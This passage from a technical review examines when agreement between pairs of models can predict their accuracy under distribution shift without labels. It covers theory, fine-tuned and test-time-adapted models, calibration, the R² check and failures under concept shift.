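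The inputs are normally distributed around zero, and the shift changes their covariance. The true value is a linear function of the input plus noise. The results hold in the limit where the number of training examples, the dimension of the data and the width of the random layer all grow in proportion.

Each point represents a pair of models of the same width, and the width varies between points. Whether the points form a line depends on what the two models in a pair share. The table applies to models whose random layer has more units than there are training examples and that are fitted without a penalty on the size of the weights.

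| What the two models share | Relation between ID and OOD disagreement | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Exact line | Generally not zero |
| The training data | Exact line | Zero |
| The random first layer | No line | None |

In the formulas, the disagreement between two models that share their training data is the product of a factor that depends on the width and is the same for ID and OOD data, and a factor that depends on the distribution but not on the width. Dividing OOD by ID disagreement cancels the first factor, so the ratio is the same at every width and the points lie on a line through the origin. Training the models on separate data adds a term that does not depend on the width, which only shifts the line. If the models share the random layer instead of the training data, the disagreement contains two width-dependent terms that change at different rates, so the points follow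 a curve. The points also don't form a line if the random layer has fewer units than there are training examples.

In the two cases with a line, its slope is the same as that of the line for error. The intercepts generally differ, because an error that every model makes causes no disagreement. The expected squared error (leaving out the noise in the labels) splits into a bias and a variance. The bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible models, and the variance measures how far single models scatter around that average. Two independent models differ by twice the variance on average, so

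error = bias + ½ × disagreement

Now suppose OOD disagreement is a × ID disagreement + b. Substituting this into the formula for OOD error gives

OOD error = a × ID error + ½b + (OOD bias − a × ID bias)

The bias does not depend on the width here, so this is again a line with slope a. Its intercept contains the biases, which cannot be inferred from disagreement. If the slope is 2, b is zero and the shift raises the bias from 0.1 to 0.4, the error line lies 0.2 above the disagreement line. An estimate based on disagreement would then put every model's error on the shifted data 0.2 too low. In the extreme case of very wide models trained on the same data, the predictions become identical, so the disagreement vanishes even though the error remains.

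Ridge regularization, which penalizes large weights during training, destroys the exact line but leaves an approximate one. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the deviation for models that share their training data is at most

C × (√(ψλ) + ψλ + λ√(ψλ)) / (1 − ψ/φ + √(ψλ))²

Here ψ is the data dimension divided by the width, φ is the data dimension divided by the number of training examples, and C does not depend on the width or the penalty. The deviation vanishes as the penalty goes to zero or as the random layer gets very wide. The bound is weakest when the width is close to the number of training examples, where the denominator is small. A similar bound for independent models has an extra λ in the numerator, so a penalty can leave some deviation even at very large widths. The error line holds approximately in the same way.

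Lee and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10C, a corrupted version of a small ImageNet, and Camelyon17, turning each into a two-class problem with labels 0 and 1. They trained models with 3,000 to 49,000 random features on 1,000 examples. Disagreement between models trained on the same data fell on a line for each dataset, even though real images are not normally distributed. They could predict the slope of each line from the covariances of the ID and OOD inputs, without labels.

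The errors showed no clear line on the corrupted ImageNet and Camelyon17. Lee and colleagues attribute this to concept shift, a change in which label is correct for a given input. Disagreement does not involve labels, so concept shift cannot affect its line. A user would have seen a clean disagreement line in both cases and had no reason to doubt it. At least for random features models and squared error, this contradicts the 2022 empirical rule that weak accuracy lines come with weak agreement lines.

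### What the theories leave open about deep networks

The two theories disagree about intercepts largely because they measure different things.

| | Random features regression (2023) | Gaussian classes (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict a number | Choose between two classes |
| Scale of the plot | Squared differences | Probit of accuracy and agreement |
| What varies along the line | Width of the random layer | Closeness to the optimal classifier |
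| Shift for which the lines are compared | Change of covariance | Change of scale only |
| Slopes | Proved equal | Nearly equal if ρ is in the right range |
| Intercepts | Generally different | Both zero |

Neither theory covers networks that learn their own features. In the 2023 model the first layer never changes, and the 2025 classifiers have no hidden layer. All the classifiers in the 2025 theory also use the same features, whereas the lines measured in 2022 included pairs of networks with different architectures and therefore different features. One can still compute the correlation between the scores of two such networks, but no one has proved that it falls in the range where the lines match. No one has proved either that shifts such as the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 act like a change of scale on the features of a trained network.

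The 2025 theory doesn't directly explain why the intercepts match in practice, either. With two equally common classes, chance level is 50%, which is zero on the probit scale. Both lines pass through that point, so both intercepts are zero. But the lines measured for CIFAR-10 networks have intercepts between −0.20 and −0.29.

These intercepts may have a similar origin, though. With ten classes, a model that guesses at random is right 10% of the time, and two models that guess independently agree 10% of the time. If we extend the accuracy and agreement lines for CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, fog and snow down to 10% on the ID data, all eight give an OOD value between 8.8% and 10.6%. Both kinds of line pass close to the chance-level point, as they do in the Gaussian model. Two lines through the same point have the same intercept if they have the same slope. On CIFAR-10.2, where the slopes differ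 most, the intercepts also differ most. This is only a pattern in four shifts of the same photos, but it suggests that for these networks we mainly still need to explain why the slopes match.

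## How the training of the models decides whether the lines match

In the Gaussian model, the agreement line matches the accuracy line only if the two classifiers in a pair are somewhat similar, but not too similar. How similar real classifiers are depends largely on how they were trained. Most of the networks that Baek and colleagues collected in 2022 started from random weights and were trained on the task for many epochs. Many developers now start from a large pretrained model and fine-tune it only lightly, so two classifiers made from the same model can have nearly all their weights in common.

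### How far agreement has to fall

Two ten-class classifiers might each be right on 90% of ID inputs and 70% of OOD inputs, and agree on 88% of ID inputs. An accuracy line with a slope of 0.8 would map 88% ID to 67% OOD. For the lines to match, the classifiers' agreement therefore has to drop by 21 points, about as much as their accuracy.

How much agreement drops depends on how much the two classifiers' new mistakes overlap. If both give the same wrong labels to the same additional inputs, they still agree on 88% of the shifted data. If their mistakes on shifted data are independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, they agree on only 50%. The lines match when agreement is somewhere between these extremes.

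Too much agreement makes the estimates too high. Pairs that agree equally often on ID and OOD data lie on the diagonal of the plot, so the fitted line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. ALine-S then estimates that each model's OOD accuracy equals its ID accuracy, which here would give 90% instead of the true 70%. This error does not lower R², because the points all lie exactly on the fitted line.

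### One pretrained model, three kinds of randomness

Saxena and colleagues tested whether light fine-tuning moves models towards the diagonal by making many classifiers from a single pretrained model and varying one source of randomness at a time.

They began with a version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images. They froze its weights and trained linear probes on its features, in three collections:

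- Random heads: each probe, or "head", starts from different random weights.
- Data order: the probes start from the same weights and train on the same data in different orders.
- Data subsets: the probes start from the same weights, but each trains on its own random 10% of the data.

The probes fell on one accuracy line whichever kind of randomness produced them, but only random heads gave an agreement line with about the same slope and intercept. With different data orders or subsets, agreement fell much less on the shifted data and the agreement line was close to the diagonal. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, the MAPE of ALine-D was 14.64% with random heads, 37.01% with different data orders and 35.85% with different subsets.

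The same comparison with language models used GPT-2 Medium, OPT-125M and BERT, all small and old by current standards. One task was question answering, where the head scores each word of the passage as a possible start or end of the answer. The other was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For this task, the models were trained on a mixed collection of texts (MNLI) and tested on sentences based on photo captions (SNLI). In most of these runs, training changed all the weights, not just the head, but with a very small learning rate.

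| Base model | What was trained | Shifted test set | MAPE, random heads | MAPE, data order | MAPE, data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Head only | CIFAR-10C | 14.64% | 37.01% | 35.85% |
| CLIP | All weights | CIFAR-10C | 29.37% | 69.98% | 33.57% |
| GPT-2 Medium | All weights | Questions on Amazon reviews | 6.34% | 10.30% | 16.21% |
| GPT-2 Medium | All weights | Questions on Reddit posts | 3.48% | 9.59% | 13.94% |
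| OPT-125M | All weights | Questions on Amazon reviews | 6.54% | 11.37% | 11.15% |
| BERT | All weights | Questions on Amazon reviews | 14.70% | 16.55% | 22.13% |
| OPT-125M | All weights | SNLI | 11.70% | 15.40% | 15.50% |
| OPT-125M | Head only | SNLI | 5.4% | 12.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Head only | SNLI | 5.9% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Random heads have the lowest error in every row but the last. They also do best on Reddit questions with OPT-125M and BERT, and in four tests on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of 65 everyday objects in four styles. Winning 14 of 15 comparisons is strong evidence that random heads are the best of the three choices, but their advantage varies a lot. For BERT on Amazon reviews, their error is less than 2 percentage points lower than that of different data orders.

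Even the best of the three collections can give a poor estimate. With all of CLIP's weights trained, the error with random heads was 29.37%, or about 18 points for a model with a true accuracy of 60%. Some of the errors on CIFAR-10C come from corruptions without a strong line. When Saxena and colleagues left out the corruptions with an agreement R² of 0.95 or less, the error of the CLIP probes with random heads fell to 5.44%. But on OfficeHome, where they excluded nothing, ALine-S was still off by 10% to 14%.

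MAPE can also exaggerate the differences between collections. One OfficeHome collection, trained on different subsets of ordinary photos, has a MAPE of 3,078%. Since estimated accuracy cannot exceed 100%, an average that high requires at least one model with a true accuracy of about 3% or less. Such a model dominates the score even though it is useless in practice.

The models trained on data subsets had only a tenth of the data, which is another disadvantage in this comparison. But a lack of data can't be the main problem, because the models with different data orders trained on all of it and their agreement lines were also too close to the diagonal.

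Saxena and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size of the CLIP probes, and again only random heads made the lines match. With GPT-2, they tried three methods that train only a small number of weights, including LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Under all three methods, the lines matched with random heads but not with different data orders or subsets.

### Why the starting weights matter so much

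Saxena and colleagues don't explain theoretically why the random head matters, but the later Gaussian theory suggests a reason. A lightly trained probe keeps part of its random initialization. Probes that start from the same weights share this part, and training on similar data then moves them in a similar direction. In the Gaussian model, two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 80% have a similarity score of 0.27 if their random parts are independent and 0.97 if those parts are identical.

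On this account, training linear probes for longer would eventually remove the useful differences as well. The usual training loss for a linear probe has no separate local minima where runs could get stuck, so probes trained for long enough on the same data should converge on nearly the same predictions wherever they started. The collections of CLIP probes work because many of them stop training well before that point.

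Deep networks trained from scratch behave differently. Their training loss has many solutions, and small differences early in training can lead to very different final weights. Saxena and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 from random weights for up to 200 epochs and tested them on the snow corruption. All three kinds of randomness gave matching lines. The experiment covered only one architecture and one corruption, but it fits the results from 2022, when even checkpoints from a single training run lay on the line.

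The three sources also rank differently than they did without a shift, where Jiang and colleagues found that different training data brought disagreement closest to error. For the fine-tuned models, varying the training data usually worked poorly, while varying the starting weights usually worked well.

The two studies' findings are compatible because they concern different measurements. Jiang and colleagues compared disagreement with error on ID data, whereas the agreement line depends on how much agreement changes from ID to OOD data. A collection of models can have the right amount of agreement on ID data but lose too little of it under a shift. The studies also differ in the amount of training, since Jiang and colleagues trained deep networks from scratch.

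### The claim about neural networks

The CLIP probes are linear models, and their lines match when each probe starts from a different random head. This contradicts the 2022 conclusion that the match is specific to neural networks. The lines don't match when the probes start from the same head and see the training data in different orders, even though the features and the kind of classifier are the same. The match is therefore better described as a property of a collection of models than of a type of model.

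The lines can match without neural features. CLIP is a neural network, but the lines also matched for the linear classifiers in the Gaussian simulations. It remains unclear whether the lines failed to match for the linear models of 2022 because of their pixel inputs, the way they were trained, or both.

Making such a collection takes few labels. Saxena and colleagues also trained CLIP probes with randomly initialized heads on only ten labelled photos per CIFAR-10 class, and the accuracy and agreement lines still matched. A hospital with a frozen image model and a small labelled set could train dozens of these probes with very little compute, as long as each one gets a different random start.

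### Collections with several base models

Instead of varying one pretrained model, a user can combine classifiers built from several, but this could fail in two ways. Models pretrained on different data may have different OOD accuracies at the same ID accuracy, so they would not share an accuracy line. Or they may share one, but the agreement of each pair may depend on how similar the two pretraining datasets were, which would scatter the agreement points.

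Saxena and colleagues found neither problem in language models. They fine-tuned 11 base models, ranging from OPT-125M and the four sizes of GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These models had been pretrained on different mixtures of text, including books, news, web pages and Reddit posts. On both question answering and sentence classification, the fine-tuned models fell on one accuracy line, and pairs of them fell on an agreement line with nearly the same slope and intercept.

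The errors were also small when the collection combined several base models and random heads. ALine-D had a MAPE of 3.61% on the Amazon questions and 2.90% on SNLI, compared with 6.34% and 11.70% for the collections based on a single model. The mixed collection did no better on the Reddit questions, where its error was 3.61%, compared with 3.48% for GPT-2 Medium alone. The mixed collection also contains larger and better models, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of mixing.

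Some of the shifts in this experiment are too mild to test well whether the lines match. Performance hardly drops on questions about new Wikipedia articles or *New York Times* articles, or on a second MNLI test set with other kinds of text. When accuracy barely changes, the accuracy line is close to the diagonal, and the agreement line of a collection of overly similar models would match it too. The Amazon, Reddit and SNLI results are much better evidence.

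Saxena and colleagues suspect that the language models fell on the same line because their pretraining texts had a lot in common. Earlier research on image models found that linear probes on CLIP and on three other pretrained networks (EfficientNet, ViT and BYOL) had different OOD accuracies at the same ID accuracy. Combining such models is risky because one agreement line can't describe a collection with several accuracy lines. But Saxena and colleagues did not test a mixed collection of image models.

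*ODP-Bench* includes a mixed collection of 30 image models per setting for several datasets with changes in style, background or camera location. Half are ResNet-50 networks and half are vision transformers, and the models in each half started from supervised, self-supervised or CLIP pretrained weights. Most estimators in the benchmark did well on artificial corruptions and poorly on natural shifts. This result doesn't show how much of the difficulty on natural shifts comes from mixing kinds of pretraining and how much comes from the shifts themselves.

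### Models that write their answers

The question-answering models described so far mark a stretch of the passage as the answer. In an appendix, Saxena and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write the answer as new text. This model needs no additional head, so they replaced random heads with random starting weights for the LoRA matrices. All three kinds of randomness now gave matching lines.

| Questions about | MAPE, random LoRA weights | MAPE, data order | MAPE, data subsets |
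|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 13.93% | 12.05% | 16.43% |
| Reddit posts | 6.6% | 6.57% | 10.08% |
| New Wikipedia articles | 4.88% | 5.91% | 7.47% |
| *New York Times* articles | 5.06% | 5.41% | 8.32% |

These are the errors of ALine-S. Different data orders work about as well as random starting weights here, and subsets are somewhat worse. Saxena and colleagues think this is because a model that writes its answer chooses each word from its whole vocabulary, which gives two models many more ways to differ than choosing where the answer starts and ends in the same passage.

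Training also differed, which could be part of the explanation. The learning rate was 0.0001 for the models that generated answers but 0.0000002 for GPT-2 Medium when it learned to mark them. Rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the generative models may have moved further from their shared starting point. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of free-form answers.

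These generative models were also rather weak. On the Amazon questions, the estimates with random LoRA weights were off by 3.5 F1 points on average, with a MAPE of 13.93%, which implies that typical F1 scores were only around 25. The lines also matched for a combined collection of generative GPT and OPT models, on these four test sets and on a set of translated questions from a Spanish–English dataset. All the answers were short, and Saxena and colleagues left long-form text to future work.

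### Networks that adapt while in use

Training can also continue after deployment through test-time adaptation to unlabelled shifted data. Many networks normalise their internal features with averages and spreads measured during training. The simplest form of adaptation recomputes these from the new data. TENT also updates some of the weights in the normalisation layers to make the network's predictions more confident.

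Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) examined the accuracy and agreement lines of adapted networks in *Reliable Test-Time Adaptation via Agreement-on-the-Line*, the first version of a paper they presented at NeurIPS 2024 under a later title. The lines improved most on shifts where unadapted networks had no usable line. On CIFAR-10 photos with the strongest level of Gaussian noise, the R² values for accuracy and agreement were 0.16 or less before adaptation and 0.95 after adaptation with ETA, a method related to TENT. The two lines also moved closer together.

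On CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and fMoW, the lines were strong before adaptation and stayed strong after it, even where adaptation made the networks less accurate. A strong line after adaptation therefore makes accuracy easier to estimate, but does not show that adaptation improved accuracy.

#### Why adaptation strengthens the lines

The later version of the paper connects this result to the theory of scale shifts. Kim and colleagues found that, after adaptation, the features a network passes to its final classifier differed between ID and OOD data by roughly a single change of scale, even when the original corruption was more complicated. In the Gaussian model, a change of scale puts all linear classifiers on one accuracy line.

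Normalisation can simplify a shift. Suppose a feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that separates the classes at zero is right 84% of the time. If a corruption adds 1 to the feature on every input, accuracy drops to 74%, because the classifier now gets half of the second class wrong. Subtracting the average of the shifted data removes this offset and restores the 84%. Such offsets reduce some networks' accuracy more than others', so removing them can bring the accuracies back towards a common line.

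This explains the accuracy line better than the agreement line, which also depends on how similar the models are. Most of the networks in these tests had different architectures and were trained separately, which probably helped the lines match.

#### Estimating the effect of adaptation

Adaptation sometimes lowers accuracy, and a user without labels can't directly see when that happens. Kim and colleagues used ALine to estimate accuracy before and after adaptation. In the 2023 version, adapting with TENT reduced ALine-D's mean absolute error from 5.17 to 0.53 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 photos and from 8.20 to 0.67 (0.88 in the later version) on corrupted CIFAR-100 photos. The improvement was smaller on corrupted ImageNet photos, from 5.87 to 4.18 points, and on ImageNet-R, from 7.62 to 3.44.

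The user can decide whether to adapt at all from the difference between the two estimates. The table compares the estimated effect of TENT with its actual effect.

| Shifted test set | Actual change in accuracy (points) | Estimated change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10C snow | +4.09 | +4.45 |
| CIFAR-100C brightness | +6.79 | +8.24 |
| ImageNet-C Gaussian noise | +25.79 | +14.64 |
| ImageNet-R | +6.19 | +2.52 |
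| CIFAR-10.1 | −2.10 | −1.68 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | −1.80 | −1.65 |
| ImageNetV2 | −1.18 | −3.42 |
| fMoW | +0.37 | +1.03 |

The estimates have the right sign in all 32 cases, which include the eight rows here and the same shifts for three other adaptation methods that Kim and colleagues tested. On fMoW the actual changes are all below one point, so some of the correct signs there may be luck. The estimates of the size of the change are less reliable. On ImageNet photos with Gaussian noise, the estimated benefit is little more than half the real one, although it would still lead to the right decision.

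A change in accuracy can be easier to estimate than the accuracy itself. On CIFAR-10.2, the original 2022 accuracy estimates were off by almost 4 points on average, but the estimated effect of adaptation is off by only 0.15 points. If the estimates before and after adaptation are wrong by similar amounts in the same direction, the errors largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

#### Calibrating without labels

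Methods that make predictions more confident can leave a network overconfident. The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw class scores by a number τ before converting them into probabilities. A higher τ gives less confident predictions and leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Normally τ is fitted on labelled data. Kim and colleagues choose it so that average confidence equals the accuracy that ALine estimates:

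E[max_c softmax_c(f(X)/τ)] = estimated OOD accuracy

Here f(X) stands for the raw scores, which softmax converts into one probability per class. If a network is 90% confident on average but ALine estimates its accuracy at 75%, τ goes up until average confidence is 75%.

They measured the result by expected calibration error, which groups inputs by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For networks adapted with TENT on corrupted CIFAR-100 photos, the error fell from 13.40% to 2.10%. The best possible τ, chosen with labels, gives 2.06%. On corrupted ImageNet photos, the error fell from 7.38% to 4.56%, while the best possible τ gives 2.94%.

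The method depends on a good accuracy estimate. It slightly raised the calibration error, from 15.25% to 15.82%, for unadapted networks on corrupted CIFAR-100 photos, where the lines are weaker. Choosing τ with labels would have lowered the error to 3.09%. Kirsch and Gal's objection applies here too, since the user needs labels to check whether the calibration worked.

#### Choosing the settings

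Adaptation has its own settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and a bad choice can ruin a network. Kim and colleagues try many settings and keep the one with the highest ID accuracy, which should work if the adapted networks lie on a rising accuracy line. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, choosing TENT's learning rate this way gave an average accuracy 0.72 points lower than choosing it with OOD labels.

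Choosing the learning rate this way worked less well on other data. On corrupted ImageNet photos, it lost 9.70 points with TENT and more than 6 points with the two other methods tested. This is consistent with the finding that networks adapted with very small learning rates deviate from the line on those photos. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, the two shifts that had no usable line in 2022, it lost 1.14 and 3.17 points with TENT.

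Test-time training (TTT), an older method, failed in a different way. It adapts a network by training it to predict how photos have been rotated, which needs no human labels. When Kim and colleagues varied TTT's learning rate, better ID accuracy went with worse OOD accuracy, and the agreement line did not match the accuracy line. The selected settings lost 3.71 points of accuracy even on corrupted CIFAR-10 photos. The lines did match when the architecture was varied instead. Kim and colleagues also report failures with T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier, and with networks that use layer normalisation, which doesn't rely on averages over a batch.

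Training a model on its own predictions can also reward agreement that has nothing to do with accuracy. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) drew the same data as a chart in eight styles and asked open vision-language models questions about each version. They then fine-tuned the models on the most common answers, and accuracy fell in all five runs. They argue that such training concentrates a model's errors on the same wrong answers, which makes agreement a weaker sign of correctness. They measured a model's agreement with itself, not with other models, but two models trained on a shared consensus could develop the same problem.

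### Models used without fine-tuning

Users of current language models often skip fine-tuning and instead describe the task in a prompt. Saxena and colleagues tested this zero-shot use on checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They found no strong linear relation between the two datasets for either F1 or F1 agreement, and concluded that the method can't reliably predict the zero-shot performance of pretrained checkpoints.

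Part of the problem may be that zero-shot use has no clear ID dataset. Fine-tuning on SQuAD makes SQuAD the ID dataset, but a model pretrained on a large share of the web may have trained on text like either test set, and the proportion of each can change from one checkpoint to the next. However, the evidence comes from a single model's pretraining run, so it doesn't show what would happen with a collection of finished models from different developers, which is closer to how people would use the method now.

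As of late 2026, no published work appears to test whether the accuracy and agreement lines match for current vision-language or language models. Some recent work measures agreement between such models but does not compare ID and OOD lines.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) tested 40 open vision-language models on questions about whether an object is present in a photo, and used agreement as one of several baselines for choosing a model. Outside one photo collection, ranking models by agreement or by how often they matched the majority answer gave average rank correlations with the true order of 0.38 to 0.90, depending on the type of test. Agreement therefore still helps identify which of these models are better, but these correlations do not measure the slope or intercept that ALine needs.

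*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares tasks instead of models. Three language models (DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5-Turbo and Qwen3.5-Plus) inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The more often the three agreed in a setting, the more accurate they were, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A researcher could therefore use agreement to judge whether the models are likely to do well on a new population. Estimating their actual accuracy would require fitting a relation between agreement and accuracy, and eight settings are few for that.

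In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), four commercial models read the direction of symbols on eye charts, each in two modes. The share of answers that matched the majority was almost the same as accuracy, with a correlation of 0.998 across the eight combinations of model and mode. One version of GPT matched the majority on 97.2% of symbols and was correct on 97.0%, while a version of Gemini matched on 44.2% and was correct on 43.0%. Agreement tracked accuracy because the majority was usually correct. On one chart, however, every symbol pointed right and the models shared a tendency to answer "right", so the majority would have been correct even if no model had read the symbols.

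## When the estimate fails, and which failures the check can detect

An estimate from the agreement line can fail because the agreement points scatter instead of forming a line, which a user can see without labels. It can also fail because the points form a clean line that differs from the accuracy line. In that case, the agreement plot looks the same as it would if the estimate were right.

### Scattered agreement points

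The clearest examples of scatter from 2022 are Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where Baek and colleagues ran ALine despite the weak lines.

| Shifted test set | R² of the agreement line | ALine-S error (points) | ALine-D error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 8.31 | 5.47 |
| iWildCam | 0.424 | 6.01 | 4.95 |

Where the agreement line is weak, ALine-D's errors are more than three times the 1.5 points it averages on the eight shifts with a strong line. A weak line therefore warns that the estimate may be poor. Baek and colleagues see this as ALine's advantage over other label-free methods, which offer no way to tell when they will work. But a strong line doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line had an R² of 0.996, yet ALine-D's error was 3.93 points, only one point lower than on iWildCam.

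ALine-D beats ALine-S by 2.8 points on Camelyon17 and 1.1 on iWildCam, compared with about 0.2 on average where the linear correlation is strong. ALine-D corrects for models that fall off the line, which probably helps more when there are many of them. Baek and colleagues leave the explanation to further study.

Differences in staining between hospitals and the small number of slides explain part of the scatter on Camelyon17. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, point to another cause. They started from ten DenseNets that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. The ten had similar ID accuracy, but their accuracy at the new hospital varied a lot. This is usually called underspecification. Several features of the training images predict the label about equally well, and training doesn't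 determine which of them a network will use. Two such networks can agree on nearly all ID images but disagree at a new hospital, and how much they disagree depends on which features each one uses. That would scatter the agreement points as well as the accuracies.

The cause is less clear for iWildCam. Baek and colleagues report that pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch follow the same trend on this dataset, so mixing the two may not explain the failure, even though Miller and colleagues got a much better accuracy line with pretrained networks than with networks trained from scratch.

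The strength of the agreement line depends on the models as well as the shift. When Saxena and colleagues later tested linear classifiers on CLIP features, the agreement R² rose to 0.59 on Camelyon17 and 0.85 on iWildCam. A shift that gives a weak line with one collection of models may therefore give a stronger one with another.

### The cut-off at 0.95

In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues' main comparison leaves out the 12 shifts with an agreement R² of 0.95 or less. They list these shifts separately and give the errors as MAPE instead of in points.

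| Excluded shift | Agreement R² | ALine-S MAPE | ALine-D MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10C Gaussian noise | 0.85 | 56.67% | 65.59% |
| CIFAR-10C glass blur | 0.89 | 44.97% | 44.24% |
| CIFAR-10C shot noise | 0.89 | 37.60% | 45.02% |
| CIFAR-10C speckle noise | 0.90 | 30.13% | 36.67% |
| CIFAR-100C Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 32.21% | 34.98% |
| CIFAR-100C glass blur | 0.93 | 63.45% | 66.03% |
| ImageNet-C Gaussian noise | 0.89 | 47.26% | 50.10% |
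| ImageNet-C glass blur | 0.87 | 71.84% | 74.20% |
| ImageNet-C impulse noise | 0.88 | 59.68% | 62.86% |
| ImageNet-C shot noise | 0.88 | 51.12% | 53.89% |
| iWildCam | 0.85 | 25.29% | 22.05% |
| Camelyon17 | 0.59 | 6.44% | 10.14% |

ALine-D's average error is 47% on these 12 shifts and 8% on the 16 entries in the main comparison. The exclusions also change individual entries a lot. The main comparison gives an error of 5.44% for CIFAR-10C, averaged over 15 of the 19 corruptions, but the average over all 19 is about 14%. Adding the four excluded ImageNet-C corruptions would raise the ImageNet-C error from 15% to 25% or slightly more.

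The exclusions are partly fair, because a user can compute the agreement R² without labels and apply the same rule. The published averages then describe the errors of a user who makes no estimate when the check fails, rather than those of someone who runs ALine on every new dataset. The rule also removes shifts on which an estimate would be especially valuable, since the noise and blur corruptions with weak agreement lines tend to reduce accuracy most. On 11 of the 12 excluded shifts, a method that uses the models' confidence had a lower error than ALine-D.

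The cut-off is arbitrary, and among the excluded shifts R² predicts the size of the error poorly. Camelyon17 has by far the lowest R² but the smallest error, while glass blur on CIFAR-100 has an R² of 0.93 and an error of 66%. This is partly because MAPE tends to be lower on two-class tasks, where true accuracies are rarely far below 50%. Even so, fMoW passed the check with an ALine-D error of 14.26%, higher than the error on Camelyon17.

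R² also depends on how widely the models are spread. Suppose the agreement line has a slope of 0.8 and the points scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the probit scale, or about 3 percentage points near 80% agreement. If the pairs' ID agreements have a standard deviation of 0.2 on that scale, R² is

(0.8 × 0.2)² / [(0.8 × 0.2)² + 0.1²] = 0.72

With a standard deviation of 0.6, R² is 0.96. The second collection passes the check and the first doesn't, although the line describes both equally well. A user can therefore learn more from the typical distance of the points from the line, converted to percentage points, than from R² alone.

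When the check fails, an accuracy line may still exist. In Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter's 2025 tests of CLIP classifiers, for example, accuracy followed a line more closely than agreement did under several kinds of noise. Such a false alarm deprives the user of an estimate that might have been good, but it doesn't leave them with a wrong one.

A user needs to repeat the check for each new dataset, because performance on one shift can reveal little about performance on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), the language model OPT-30B was trained on 128 examples from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. It scored 96.1% on new SNLI pairs and 86.0% on MNLI, another set of the same kind. On PAWS, which tests whether a model recognises paraphrases, it scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing. The researchers also compared how performance on different test sets changed during training,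 after removing the effect of in-domain accuracy. Performance on two test sets could rise and fall together for one model and move in opposite directions for another, with no general pattern.

### When the correct labels change

Concept shift changes the correct labels but not the agreement plot. Suppose a new hospital has 1,000 scans, 200 of which show a faint shadow. The original hospital recorded such scans as normal, but the new one counts them as pneumonia, so the correct label has changed for a fifth of the scans.

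| Classifier | Correct by the old rule | Correct by the old rule among the 200 | Correct by the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 190 | 720 |
| B | 850 | 170 | 710 |
| C | 800 | 100 | 800 |

Because there are only two possible labels, every right answer on the 200 scans becomes wrong, and vice versa. Classifier A, for example, loses 190 correct answers and gains 10, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 72%. Classifier C, the least accurate of the three under the old rule, becomes the most accurate.

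The classifiers' predictions have not changed, so every pair agrees as often as before. The fitted line, its R² and the ALine estimates therefore stay the same. If those estimates were correct under the old rule, they are now 18 points too high for A, 14 points too high for B and still correct for C.

The ranking can survive if the relabelled inputs are a random fifth. A two-class model with accuracy p then has a new accuracy of

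0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

which turns 90% into 74% and 80% into 68%. The better model remains better, but ALine overestimates both by more than 10 points.

Lee and colleagues suspected concept shift when their random features models had a clear disagreement line on Camelyon17 but no clear error line. The later bound that partly rules out such cases for Gaussian classes does not apply here, because the relabelled scans no longer fit its assumptions about the classes.

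A mild version of the same problem could explain the result on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line is about 4 points too high. Wrong labels on 5% to 7% of the photos would lower the accuracy line by roughly 4 points. But shared mistakes by the networks could produce the same gap, and the agreement plot would look the same in either case.

Fifty labelled scans would usually be enough to detect an 18-point shortfall in classifier A's accuracy, because the measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 6 points. Detecting a 4-point gap like the one on CIFAR-10.2 takes about 500 labels.

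### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that methods other than agreement share this weakness. They consider a user who knows the exact distribution of inputs and labels in the familiar data and the exact distribution of inputs in the shifted data, but not the probability of each label for a given shifted input. This user can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if assumptions about the shift, combined with this information, leave a single possibility for those probabilities.

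Estimating the accuracy of arbitrary classifiers is as hard as finding the best one, in the following sense. Suppose two sets of label probabilities, q and q′, are both consistent with everything the user knows. Consider the classifier that gives each input the label whose probability under q exceeds its probability under q′ by the most. It is more accurate if q is true than if q′ is true, so the user can't know its accuracy. If only one set of probabilities is possible, the user can calculate any classifier's accuracy from it, and can also find the best classifier by choosing the most probable label for each input.

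So no single method can work for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions, but a simpler example uses whole numbers. At the original hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A shadow appears on the scans of 180 of them and of 80 of the 800 healthy patients. A classifier that diagnoses pneumonia whenever it finds a shadow is correct for 900 of the 1,000 patients, or 90%.

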